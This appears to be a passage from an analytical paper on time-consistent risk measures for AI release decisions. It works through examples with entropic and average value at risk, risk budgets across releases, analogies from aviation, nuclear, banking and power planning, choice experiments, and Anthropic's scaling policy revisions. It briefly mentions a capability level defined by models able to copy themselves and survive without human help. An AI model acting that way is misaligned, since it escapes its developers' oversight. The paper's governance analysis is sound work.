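Moving the limit changes verdicts but not the developer's ranking of releases, while a change in the developer's risk aversion can change both. With the entropic measure and γ = 0.5, a harm of 10 has weight exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and no harm has weight 1. The average weight today is 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 148.4 ≈ 17.2, so today's risk is log(17.2)/0.5 ≈ 5.69. The table gives tomorrow's figures for three values of γ, followed by today's risk computed from those figures, with γ = 0.5 in every case.

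| | γ stays at 0.5 | γ falls to 0.25 | γ rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's risk after a good result | 2.75 | 0.81 | 6.09 |
| Tomorrow's risk after a bad result | 6.83 | 4.70 | 8.39 |
| Today's risk of tomorrow's figure | 5.69 | 3.58 | 7.55 |

Only the first column matches today's risk of 5.69. The mismatches can reverse verdicts even if the tolerance stays the same. With a tolerance of 5, the developer whose γ is about to fall rejects today but is sure to accept tomorrow, when the risk will be 0.81 or 4.70. With a tolerance of 6, the developer whose γ is about to rise accepts today but is sure to reject tomorrow, when the risk will be 6.09 or 8.39.

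Rankings can also reverse. Suppose an alternative to the release, M, does a known harm of 1 after a good result and 5 after a bad one. If γ falls to 0.25, the release will have the lower risk tomorrow after either result: 0.81 against 1 if the result is good, and 4.70 against 5 if it is bad. But today the developer gives M a risk of 3.87 and the release 5.69, so it would choose M and be certain to regret the choice tomorrow.

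The general result is Proposition 37 in Acciaio and Penner's survey, and its proof takes a few lines. Let X = exp(γ_{t+1}L) be the weight that tomorrow's measure gives to the harm, and let k = γ_t/γ_{t+1}. Then today's measure gives the harm a weight of Xᵏ, so

R_t(L) = (1/γ_t) log E_t[E_{t+1}[Xᵏ]].

Tomorrow's figure is (1/γ_{t+1}) log E_{t+1}[X], and today's measure gives that figure a weight of (E_{t+1}[X])ᵏ. Hence

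R_t(R_{t+1}(L)) = (1/γ_t) log E_t[(E_{t+1}[X])ᵏ].

The two expressions differ only in whether one takes the power before or after averaging. By Jensen's inequality, if a function curves upwards, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. If γ falls, k is above 1 and the power curves upwards, so R_t(R_{t+1}(L)) ≤ R_t(L), which is rejection consistency. If γ rises, k is below 1, so the power curves downwards and the inequality reverses, which is acceptance consistency. If γ is constant, k = 1 and the two sides are equal.

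When γ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, k is 2. After a bad result, the average of X is 3.24 and its square is 10.5, while the average of X² is 30.5. After a good result, the squared average is 1.5 and the average of X² is 3.9. Today's risk of tomorrow's figure is therefore too low in both branches.

The proposition also covers a γ that depends on what the developer learns. Changes in γ break full time consistency even if they average out, whereas changes in the limit that average out don't affect the weak forms. If γ falls to 0.25 after a good result and rises to 0.75 after a bad one, its average is still 0.5, but today's risk of tomorrow's figure is 6.53 instead of 5.69. Acciaio and Penner show that full time consistency requires a constant γ if the developer knows all its values in advance. The same holds for a γ that depends on news, provided that something always remains unresolved. With Föllmer,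 they found the same pattern for streams of payments, where the dates matter as well as the amounts, in *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows* (2010). Harm that builds up while a model is in use resembles such a stream more than it resembles one final loss.

### A policy that only tightens

A foreseen tightening breaks time consistency just as a foreseen loosening does, and arguably in the worse direction, even though a policy that can only become stricter seems safe. The loosening developer in the example delays a release that it will later approve. The tightening developer approves a release at 5.69 against a tolerance of 6, knowing that the release will fail its own stricter standard tomorrow whatever the test shows. If it can withdraw the model, it loses a day. If people have already copied the model, or used it to do something irreversible, the stricter standard comes too late. Acciaio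 and Penner's criterion for regulators is to stay on the safe side at each update, and only the loosening developer meets it.

Loosening is still not safe, because a developer who relaxes the standard year after year can satisfy rejection consistency at every step and end up releasing almost anything. The result rules out a timetable under which a developer plans to be stricter later and meanwhile approves what the later standard would forbid. It is not an argument against tightening a standard that turns out to have been too lax, since the developer did not foresee that change. The remedy for a planned tightening is to bring the stricter standard forward. With γ = 1 today, the risk of the release is 7.79, and the developer refuses it.

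Many plans that sound like a tightening of the rule leave it unchanged. A rule that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models can stay the same for years while its requirements grow, because the losses it is applied to grow.

### The number of stages

The entropic measure is unusual because it is time consistent without nesting, provided γ stays constant. Average value at risk has to be nested to be consistent, and the nested value depends on how finely one divides time.

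Suppose that a catastrophe, now counted as a harm of 1, happens if and only if three independent signals all turn out bad. Each signal is bad with probability 0.1, so the catastrophe has probability 0.001. The developer measures risk using average value at risk over the worst 5% of cases.

If all three signals arrive together, the worst 5% of cases include every catastrophe, and the average harm among them is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. If the signals arrive one at a time, the nested measure is 1, so the developer has to treat a one-in-a-thousand event as if it were certain. After two bad signals, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, which is more than 5%, so the worst 5% of cases are all catastrophes and the figure is 1. After one bad signal, there is a 0.1 chance that the next figure will be 1, so the figure is again 1. The same step gives 1 today. With two stages instead of three, the figure is 0.2.

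So a developer who tests in three rounds would report fifty times the risk of one who tests once, for the same model and the same danger. The measure would penalise more frequent testing, which a safety rule should not do. Nor could anyone compare two developers' nested figures without knowing how many stages each had used.

The usual answer is to adjust the measure to the length of the stage. In this example, averaging over the worst 37% of cases (the cube root of 0.05) at each of three stages, instead of the worst 5%, brings the nested figure back to 0.02. Pichler and Schlotter (2020), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, treat the problem more generally for standard models of share prices. One of their measures is the average loss plus β times the typical amount by which losses exceed that average. As the periods become shorter and more numerous, the nested figure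 converges if β shrinks with the square root of the period's length, but may not settle on a sensible value if β stays the same. With that scaling, the risk for a simple random walk grows in proportion to the time covered. *On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation* (2013) reaches a similar limit for a family of measures that includes average value at risk, and gives an example showing that the rescaling is necessary.

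These corrections suit markets better than AI releases. A share price moves in many small steps of known size, and a trader can choose how often to look. A developer's tests are few and irregular, and nobody knows beforehand how much each will reveal, so there is no obvious stage length to scale by. The entropic measure with a constant γ needs no such scaling. For a harm of 10 and γ = 0.5, it gives the three-signal catastrophe a risk of about 0.28 whether the signals arrive in one, two or three stages.

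### Twenty releases at one per cent each

So far the developer has judged one release repeatedly. Real developers make one release after another, and a limit on each leaves the total open. If twenty independent releases each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

After a hundred releases, the cumulative probability of harm is 63%, even though each decision stays within a 1% limit and the judgements can all be time consistent. Time consistency does not rule this out because each judgement is about a different loss. To account for the accumulated risk, the developer has to define L as the harm from the whole series.

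The 18% figure assumes that the releases fail independently. If the 1% is instead the chance that all twenty models share a fatal hidden flaw, the chance of any catastrophe is only 1%, but all twenty releases fail together. The average harm is the same in both cases. With a harm of 10 per failure and γ = 0.5, the entropic measure is about 36 for twenty independent releases and 191 for twenty that share the flaw. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues that when many AI agents run on one underlying model, a fault in that model reaches all of them at once, so adding more agents does not spread the risk. Successive models from one developer may also have much in common, which makes independence a doubtful assumption.

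Instead of limiting the risk of each release, a developer can fix a total risk budget in advance. With a budget of 5% for the series, it can make five independent releases at 1% each, for a combined risk of 4.9%, and must stop before the sixth. If it wants to make twenty, each may carry a risk of only about 0.26%.

A budget has to shrink as the developer uses it. If the budget starts at 5% and a release with a 1% risk does no harm, 4.04% is left for later releases, because 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. A developer who restores the budget to 5% because the release was safe is loosening its limit, and can foresee doing so. Limiting each release to 1%, with no limit on the number of releases, amounts to restoring the budget after every safe release. A safe release may also be evidence that the models are less dangerous than the developer thought. In that case, its risk estimates for later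 releases should fall, and the same budget will allow more of them. Raising the budget as well would count the same evidence twice.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also had to deal with accumulating risk. Its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it during the total operating life of all aircraft of a given type. A type that flies more total hours therefore needs a lower failure rate per hour. The FAA began assigning numerical probabilities to system failures in 1982, mainly so that the growing number of safety-critical systems would not make a catastrophic accident more likely. Its aim covers all transport aircraft, but each applicant has to show only that its own type is safe. An AI developer that set a risk budget for its own releases would leave the same gap, because other developers' releases would add risk too.

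Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to the case of successive decisions. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* covers changes to the licensed design or operation of a reactor. It calls for each increase in the risk of core damage or of a large early release of radioactivity to be small, and for the decision process to track the cumulative effect of the changes. An operator that modifies part of an NRC-approved package of changes should check whether the package is still acceptable. The guidance also says operators should not offset a higher risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements that concern unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

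Proposals for AI are less developed. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a total risk budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, and tracks how much of it each component uses as the estimates change. It notes that the total can stay within budget while one component exceeds its share, if another uses less than its own. But the budget limits only the risk at each moment, so it would not stop the risks of twenty releases from adding up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers rely on capability thresholds, often without a safety margin for assessment errors. It describes the acceptance of overall risk as underdeveloped, and says it is unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are low.

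### Keeping to a total budget

A total budget can itself lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose the developer with one model and one test wants the overall probability of catastrophe, judged before the test, to be at most 0.04. It plans a full release after a good result and a restricted release after a bad one, where the restrictions reduce the probability of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.05. The plan's overall probability is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.035, which is within the limit. But if the result is bad and the developer applies the 0.04 limit again, the restricted release exceeds it, and the developer abandons a plan that it had good reason to approve.

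Planners who control reservoirs or stocks face the same difficulty. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, showed that limiting the probability of a final outcome can make a consistent planning problem inconsistent if the planner bases decisions only on the system's current state. Tracking the whole probability distribution of possible states restores consistency, but usually requires too much computation.

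A later paper, *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022), requires much less. The planner carries the remaining limit forward as an extra quantity alongside the state. The limit may change as new information arrives, provided that its expected change is always zero and the final outcome respects the final limit. The result assumes that the shocks at different stages are independent and take finitely many values. In the example, the developer could set the limit at 0.03 after a good result and 0.05 after a bad one. These average 0.04, and the plan remains permissible either way.

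A limit that rises after bad news can be justified if the developer offsets the larger allowance after a bad result with a smaller one after a good result, which puts the allowance where it is most useful. This justification holds only if the developer sets both limits before the test. A developer that kept a limit of 0.04 after a good result but decided it needed 0.05 after a bad one would have an average limit of 0.045, which exceeds its budget.

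### What an outsider would need to see

Suppose an outsider learns only that the developer refuses to release the model today but releases it tomorrow. With the entropic measure and a tolerance of 5, two different histories fit those facts. In one, γ stays at 0.5, the test goes well, and the risk falls from 5.69 to 2.75. In the other, the test goes badly but γ drops to 0.25, so the risk is 4.70. In this second case the evidence has become worse, and the developer releases the model only because its own standard has changed.

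To separate the two, somebody has to apply the old standard to the new evidence.

| Evidence | Old standard (γ = 0.5) | New standard (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5.69, refuse | 3.21, accept |
| After a good result | 2.75, accept | 0.81, accept |
| After a bad result | 6.83, refuse | 4.70, accept |

After a good result, the release would also have passed the old standard, so changing the standard did not affect the verdict. After a bad result, the release would still have failed the old standard. Whenever the developer revised its standard, it could judge the next release under both versions and publish the comparison.

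The comparison doesn't exactly separate the effect of the evidence from that of the new standard, because the amounts depend on which one changes first. After the bad result, the risk is about 1.0 lower than before the test. Changing the evidence first adds 1.1, and changing the standard then subtracts 2.1. Changing the standard first subtracts 2.5, and changing the evidence then adds 1.5. In both orders, the evidence raises the risk and so favours refusal.

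Without the underlying estimates, an outsider can rarely prove that a developer changed its standard. The verdicts alone show a change only if the developer accepts a release it had refused, on evidence no better than before. Even then, the outsider must know that the model and its safeguards were the same.

Estimates would allow more checks, especially if the developer recorded before each test what results it expected and what it would conclude from each. An outsider could then check whether the possible later estimates averaged out to the current one, and whether the developer drew the conclusions it had said it would. A single surprise would prove little, but if a developer gave an estimate of 2% on fifty occasions, on average no more than five of those should ever rise to 20%. Twenty such rises would be hard to attribute to chance.

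The outsider would also need a record of when the developer decided to change its standard, because only that would distinguish two cases that can produce the same public verdicts. In the first, the developer refuses a release, later rethinks its tolerance and then approves the same release. Time consistency does not forbid this change of mind. In the second, the developer had already settled on the looser standard when it refused, so it could have worked out that the refusal would not last.

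## How people, banks and power planners fare with the rule

Outsiders rarely learn what a developer had planned to do once a test's results came in. Experimenters can learn their participants' plans because they set the odds, decide when news arrives, and record choices before and after it. Their results show how often people keep to their plans when they have no reason to hide a change of mind.

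### Committing in advance

Many people choose £10 for certain over an 80% chance of £16. If the experimenter cuts both probabilities in the same proportion, more people choose the chance of £16. This is the common ratio effect, and expected utility theory rules it out.

The reduced chances can also come in two stages. Most participants lose at the first stage and leave with nothing. The rest get either £10 or the 80% gamble, depending on a choice they make either before the first stage or after surviving it. A time-consistent person who cares only about what can still happen would make the same choice either time.

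Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested such choices with real money. According to Schmidt and Seidl (2014), in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, 38% of participants took the gamble in the plain choice, 48.1% took it when both chances were reduced in a single stage, and 66% took it when they had to commit before the first stage. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that people violate timing independence, the principle that people make the same choice before the first stage as after it. Starmer (2000) called this result surprising because nearly all models of dynamic choice had assumed the principle.

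Another possible explanation is that surviving a risk changes how people choose. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested this with a choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. Some participants chose immediately. Others first had to survive either one risk or six in a row, with a 25% overall chance of survival in both cases. They found no evidence that this history affected the choice. If that holds generally, survivors choose as if they were starting afresh, and many who would have committed to the gamble beforehand would refuse it after surviving.

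But the gap may not be robust. Schmidt and Seidl offered students in Kiel either €3 or an 80% chance of €4. About 51% took the gamble in the plain choice and 50% in the two-stage version with advance commitment. Schmidt and Seidl could not explain why their result differed from the 1998 one. With about 40 students in each group, they could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points, but probably not one of 28.

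People also seem to dislike committing early. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, auctioned gambles to 40 students. In one of three problems, players had a 30% chance of reaching a choice between £4 and an 80% chance of £12. The mean bid was £4.51 if players could wait to choose until they got there, but £2.42 if they had to choose at the start. The amounts themselves are hard to take seriously, since in another problem the mean bids were £7.77 and £4.06 when the best plan was worth £2.40 on average. But the bids for early commitment were much lower in all three problems.

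### Bets on an urn with unknown contents

In the 1998 experiment the odds were known. AI developers don't know theirs, and people who dislike unknown odds find consistency harder still.

In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) used an urn with 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportion. Participants chose between betting on yellow and on blue, and then between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". A winning bet paid €4. Of the 84 participants in the analysis, 46 preferred the known chances both times, choosing yellow (10 balls in 30) and "blue or green" (20 in 30), a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion. Each participant then made the same choices again, supposing that the ball drawn was not green.

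Suppose a cautious participant judges every bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Before the news, the participant prefers "blue or green", which wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, to "yellow or green", which might win with a chance of only 1/3. If the ball isn't green, "blue or green" wins only on blue, and there may be no blue balls. "Yellow or green" wins on yellow, with a chance of at least 1/3, so the participant switches. If the ball is green, both bets win. The participant therefore ranks "yellow or green" lower before the news, even though it is certain to rank at least as high afterwards, and time consistency forbids this reversal.

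Of the 46 ambiguity-averse participants, 40 did reverse, failing to keep both of their original choices. Of all 84 participants, 32.1% were dynamically consistent, compared with 25% if everybody had chosen at random. Many more participants, 77.4%, satisfied consequentialism, which requires that only outcomes that are still possible affect a choice. Random choice would have produced 50%.

The dynamic risk measures in the earlier sections assume consequentialism, because tomorrow's figure depends only on what can still happen. Six ambiguity-averse participants gave up that principle and kept to their original choices. The developer with a total risk budget did something similar when it allowed itself a limit of 0.05 after a bad result because it would have accepted only 0.03 after a good one. So keeping to a plan can require giving weight to events that didn't happen.

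These participants only imagined the news, whereas Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, gave 157 participants real news. Their bag held 100 odd-numbered cards and 100 even-numbered ones. Each set of 100 had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown split that was the same for both sets. A bet on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even had 67 winning cards in 200, whatever the split. Once the experimenter announced that the card was odd, only the bet on blue could still win, and its chance was unknown.

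Among the ambiguity-averse participants, 47% broke dynamic consistency and 26% broke consequentialism. Of the 22 who had chosen the hedge, 17 switched to red after the announcement and four kept to their plan.

In total, 66.2% of participants were dynamically consistent, about twice the share in the earlier experiment, but this figure overstates their consistency. Many had bet on red in both cases, accepting 66 winning cards instead of 67, and then had no reason to switch. Bleichrodt and colleagues thought these people were taking a mental shortcut. Without them, the consistent share falls to 38.9%, and to 17.6% among the ambiguity-averse.

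These numbers are weak evidence of how an organisation would behave. The participants were mostly students, they decided alone, and in the card experiment a mistake cost about five cents. They also didn't know that they would have to choose again, so we don't know whether a warning would have changed their first choice. A company can argue over a decision for weeks, write down its plan and give somebody the job of enforcing it. It may also have commercial reasons, which the students lacked, to abandon the plan. Most people would want a developer to have some dislike of unknown odds, but the experiments do show that this dislike is enough to cause inconsistency, even without bad faith or a change of standard.

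### Estimates that move too much or too little

Some inconsistencies appear in the estimates themselves, before anyone makes a decision. A sound estimate should not drift in a predictable direction, but an estimate can pass that test and still swing for no good reason. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a way to detect such swings.

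Let p_t be the estimated probability of some event at date t. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty at date t is p_t(1 − p_t), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. For anyone who updates correctly,

E[Σ(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)],

so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof for one step is short. Today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's, so the expected squared change is E[p₁²] − p₀², and the expected fall in uncertainty works out to the same expression. Adding up the steps gives the full result.

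The developer in the worked model starts at 0.11 and moves to 0.02 or 0.2 with equal probability. The squared change is 0.0081 either way. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.0979 before the test to 0.0898 after it.

Suppose a team's estimate of a catastrophe rises from 2% to 20% and falls back to 2%, twice. The estimate has no trend, but the movement is 0.13 and the team is as uncertain as when it began. Uncertainty started at 0.0196 and can't fall below zero, so expected movement can't exceed 0.0196. A team that updates correctly would therefore see this much movement at most about 15% of the time. One such series is only mildly suspicious, but the same pattern in several unrelated series would suggest that the team overreacts to each new result.

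The opposite fault, revising an estimate too gradually, is easier to mistake for good practice. If a team lowers its estimate from 20% to 2% in steps of one percentage point, the movement is only 0.0018, while uncertainty falls by 0.14. Evidence strong enough to justify the final figure would normally have moved the estimate in larger and less regular steps, so the team may have known for some time roughly where its estimate would end up.

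For AI, the main advantage of this statistic is that it lets people check risk estimates without waiting for a catastrophe. But it misses two kinds of failure. A team that ignores all its test results and reports a 2% risk every week passes perfectly, because its estimate never moves and its uncertainty never falls. The statistic also measures only beliefs, so a developer that quietly raised its risk tolerance would pass too.

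### Reservoirs and fuel

Hydropower planners face a dynamic risk problem every month. Releasing water now saves fuel, but if the rains then fail, they may have to burn expensive fuel or cut off customers. In *Risk neutral and risk averse Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming method*, Shapiro, Tekaya and colleagues (2013) applied nested risk measures to planning Brazil's national power system, which depends heavily on hydropower. At each stage they combined the average cost with the average value at risk of the cost still to come. This protects the system against very expensive outcomes but raises the average cost.

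An invented example shows why a planner might use nesting. The coming season will be wet or dry with equal probability, and a dry season costs 20 whatever the planner does. After a wet season, the planner can burn fuel, which always costs 11, or rely on the reservoir, which costs 0 or 16 with equal probability. The planner measures risk as half the average cost plus half the average cost over the worst half of cases.

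| | Burn fuel after a wet season | Rely on the reservoir after a wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Risk judged today | 17.75 | 17 |
| Risk judged after a wet season | 11 | 12 |
| Nested risk today | 17.75 | 18 |

Today the planner prefers to rely on the reservoir. The dry season makes up the worst half of cases, so a possible cost of 16 after a wet season counts only through the average. Once the season has turned out wet, that 16 becomes the bad case, and the planner burns fuel instead. By today's standard, what the planner actually does has a risk of 17.75, compared with 17 for the original plan.

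The difference of 0.75 is the cost of inconsistency, and Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, developed a general method for calculating it. They observed that practitioners often choose the simpler, inconsistent objective because the nested one has no obvious meaning. So they interpreted the nested objective as a chain of certainty equivalents, which replace each uncertain future cost with the sure cost that the planner considers equally bad.

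Nesting doesn't recover the 0.75 in this example. The nested planner intends to burn fuel from the start and does so, so it acts the same way as the planner who changed course, but its forecast is reliable. If somebody has to order the fuel today, the inconsistent planner won't order it and will regret that after a wet season. A developer that plans a restricted release after a bad test, and therefore builds no capacity to delay a release, could be unprepared in the same way.

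### Bank capital

When the theory of risk measures began, banks mostly used value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed in only a given small fraction of cases. Bielecki and colleagues write that value at risk isn't time consistent, and that two pairs of researchers built time-consistent replacements by applying it recursively.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation. Its 2019 market-risk standard replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, another name for average value at risk, because value at risk ignored how large the losses beyond the cut-off might be. A bank that uses its own models calculates the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. The basic horizon is ten days, with longer horizons for positions that are harder to sell. The theorems showed that no time-consistent sequence can begin with this measure.

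The inconsistency matters little here because each day the bank recalculates its capital for the next ten days, based on the positions it then holds. Today's and tomorrow's figures therefore cover different losses, and the time-consistency equation only relates figures for the same loss. The inconsistency would matter if a bank had to hold capital today against the capital requirement it might face next week.

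A regulator who insisted on consistency would also get a much higher risk figure for the same positions. Suppose a bank's daily losses are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million. Expected shortfall over ten days is about £7.4 million, but nesting the same measure day by day gives £23.4 million. The regulator could lower the figure by averaging over a larger worst-case fraction of outcomes each day, but would then have to defend a fraction chosen for the result it gives.

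The Basel standard has one feature that a developer could copy. The regulator multiplies a bank's modelled capital figure by at least 1.5, and the multiplier rises in published steps, to as much as 2, if daily losses exceed the bank's forecasts too often over a year. Because everybody knows beforehand how much stricter the requirement will become, the regulator doesn't have to find the will to act after losses have started, and banks don't have to wonder whether it has lost its nerve.

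### Asking an institution to adopt it

A decision-maker who expects to abandon a plan can choose how to respond. Lotito explains the options in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Somebody would like to try an addictive drug and stop before it does harm, but would no longer want to stop once addicted. A naive person starts and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts, then stops as planned despite wanting to continue.

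*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* found that few of its subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, however, found that a significant proportion of participants in their experiment with unknown odds avoided inconsistency in one way or another.

An institution can arrange either remedy without unusual people. The nested planner is sophisticated by construction, because today's calculation already includes what the planner will want tomorrow. The Basel multiplier makes a regulator resolute, because the rules already set the response to bad news. But resolve helps only if the plan is good, so a developer should drop its plan if a test reveals a danger that nobody had thought of.

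Full time consistency seems too much to ask of an AI developer at present. Power planners can calculate nested figures because they make the same kind of decision every month and have long records of river flows, but a developer has neither advantage. The weak forms require much less. A developer that has written down its verdict for each possible test result only has to check that it isn't sure to reverse today's verdict.

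## What developers' written policies and the law say about later decisions

A developer's written rules can tie its later release decisions to its earlier ones. Some clauses keep it from approving a release today that its own later standard is sure to forbid, the problem weak rejection consistency addresses. Others keep it from refusing a release under a standard it already expects to relax, which relates to weak acceptance consistency. No developer uses these terms, and hardly any clause puts a number on risk. But Anthropic has published every version of its policy with a list of changes, so readers can trace what happened to each promise.

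### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built its first policy on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level pairs dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs. The models of the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. If the company became able to build a model before it could meet the required safeguards, it would pause training or delay release.

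Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to go out of date. It promised to write the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the ASL-5 tests before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. This came close to choosing a risk measure before knowing which loss it would be applied to, but the promise left open how strict each new standard would be.

The testing schedule guarded against a different mistake, approving further training and then finding at the next test that the model has already become dangerous. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and every three months to catch other improvements. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level that worried the company. A model that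 barely passed one test could therefore undergo a fourfold increase before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. With such a margin, a developer will rarely approve training that leads to a model it would reject at the next test.

If a model triggered a test, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been triggered far too early and that the model wasn't close to the next level, it could write new tests and resume. This lets the developer change the test after seeing which model failed it, so readers should want more evidence than usual that the old test was wrong. Anthropic did require a board-approved revision of the public policy before training resumed.

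Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's abilities before training it. An outsider could use such forecasts to distinguish a surprising result from a change in standards. But Anthropic meant the forecasts for its own executives and board, and said they were not hard commitments.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, removed much of this rule structure. Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months, explaining that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, that the delay had improved them, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict with confidence how large a margin should be. It admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that margin.

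Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that succeeded on half of a set of autonomy tasks. In 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, and reaching it led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic made the change because it no longer believed that the abilities it had first listed required ASL-3 safeguards.

These changes loosened the policy, but Anthropic gave reasons for them that it could have learnt from a year of using the first version. Nothing in the texts suggests that it had planned the changes in 2023, so they don't break time consistency. The loss of the margin matters most, because readers could use the margin to work out that a model should stay below the danger level between tests, and under the revised policy they have to rely on the company's informal forecasts instead.

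Version 2.0 was also stricter in one respect. Passing a fixed list of tests was no longer enough, and Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company can't make that case, it acts as though the model has crossed the threshold.

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025), Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved up to stronger safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, by which time the old promise would have come due. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions both the old promise and its replacement, but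 the summary on the company's web page mentions only the replacement.

Anthropic kept a weaker promise, to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. But if the company waits until just before that point, it may already know which model the rule will apply to, which makes it easier to write a rule the model will pass.

Version 2.2 also set out how Anthropic would reverse an earlier approval. The company would re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. If a released model turned out to need safeguards that the company couldn't supply, even through interim measures, it would withdraw the model, offer a less capable one and bring the original back once the safeguards were ready. Clauses like these let a developer change its decision when the evidence changes, without changing its standard.

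### Plans for one company, recommendations for the rest

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general commitment to pause. For each capability threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 recommends security of roughly that strength to the industry, while Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its development work.

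Anthropic explained that its tests often couldn't show definitively whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards. It could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also feared that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

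Anthropic had been giving more weight to rivals' conduct for some time. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added. It envisaged loosening its restrictions because of others only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

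Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the result as a change of baseline. They point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

A developer may reserve the right to loosen its standard because of a rival and be sure that a rival will soon give it cause. Like the developer in the worked model that foresaw a looser limit, it then refuses some releases today that it knows it will accept later. It can remove this conflict by giving up the exception or by adopting the looser standard now. Anthropic's rewrite resembles the second option. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to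 prepare for. Its decisions may be more consistent as a result, but they follow a weaker standard.

### Whether version 3.0 broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he always thought of the original as a first version and that Anthropic always had the right to revise it. His main complaint is about the incentives the original created. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards in time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years.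 Teams could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security step by step and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

This is a serious argument for the change, because a fixed standard is of little use if it distorts the measurements. The theory of risk measures assumes that assessors report the figures they believe. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not presume that any loosening of the standard is dishonourable.

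The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up on the details of the new text, he adds that many people had relied on the broken promises in making important decisions. He objects that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. He regards the policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because the company can change the text at any time. In his view, the safety levels existed to bind the company, or at least to make it admit when it hadn't done what it agreed to.

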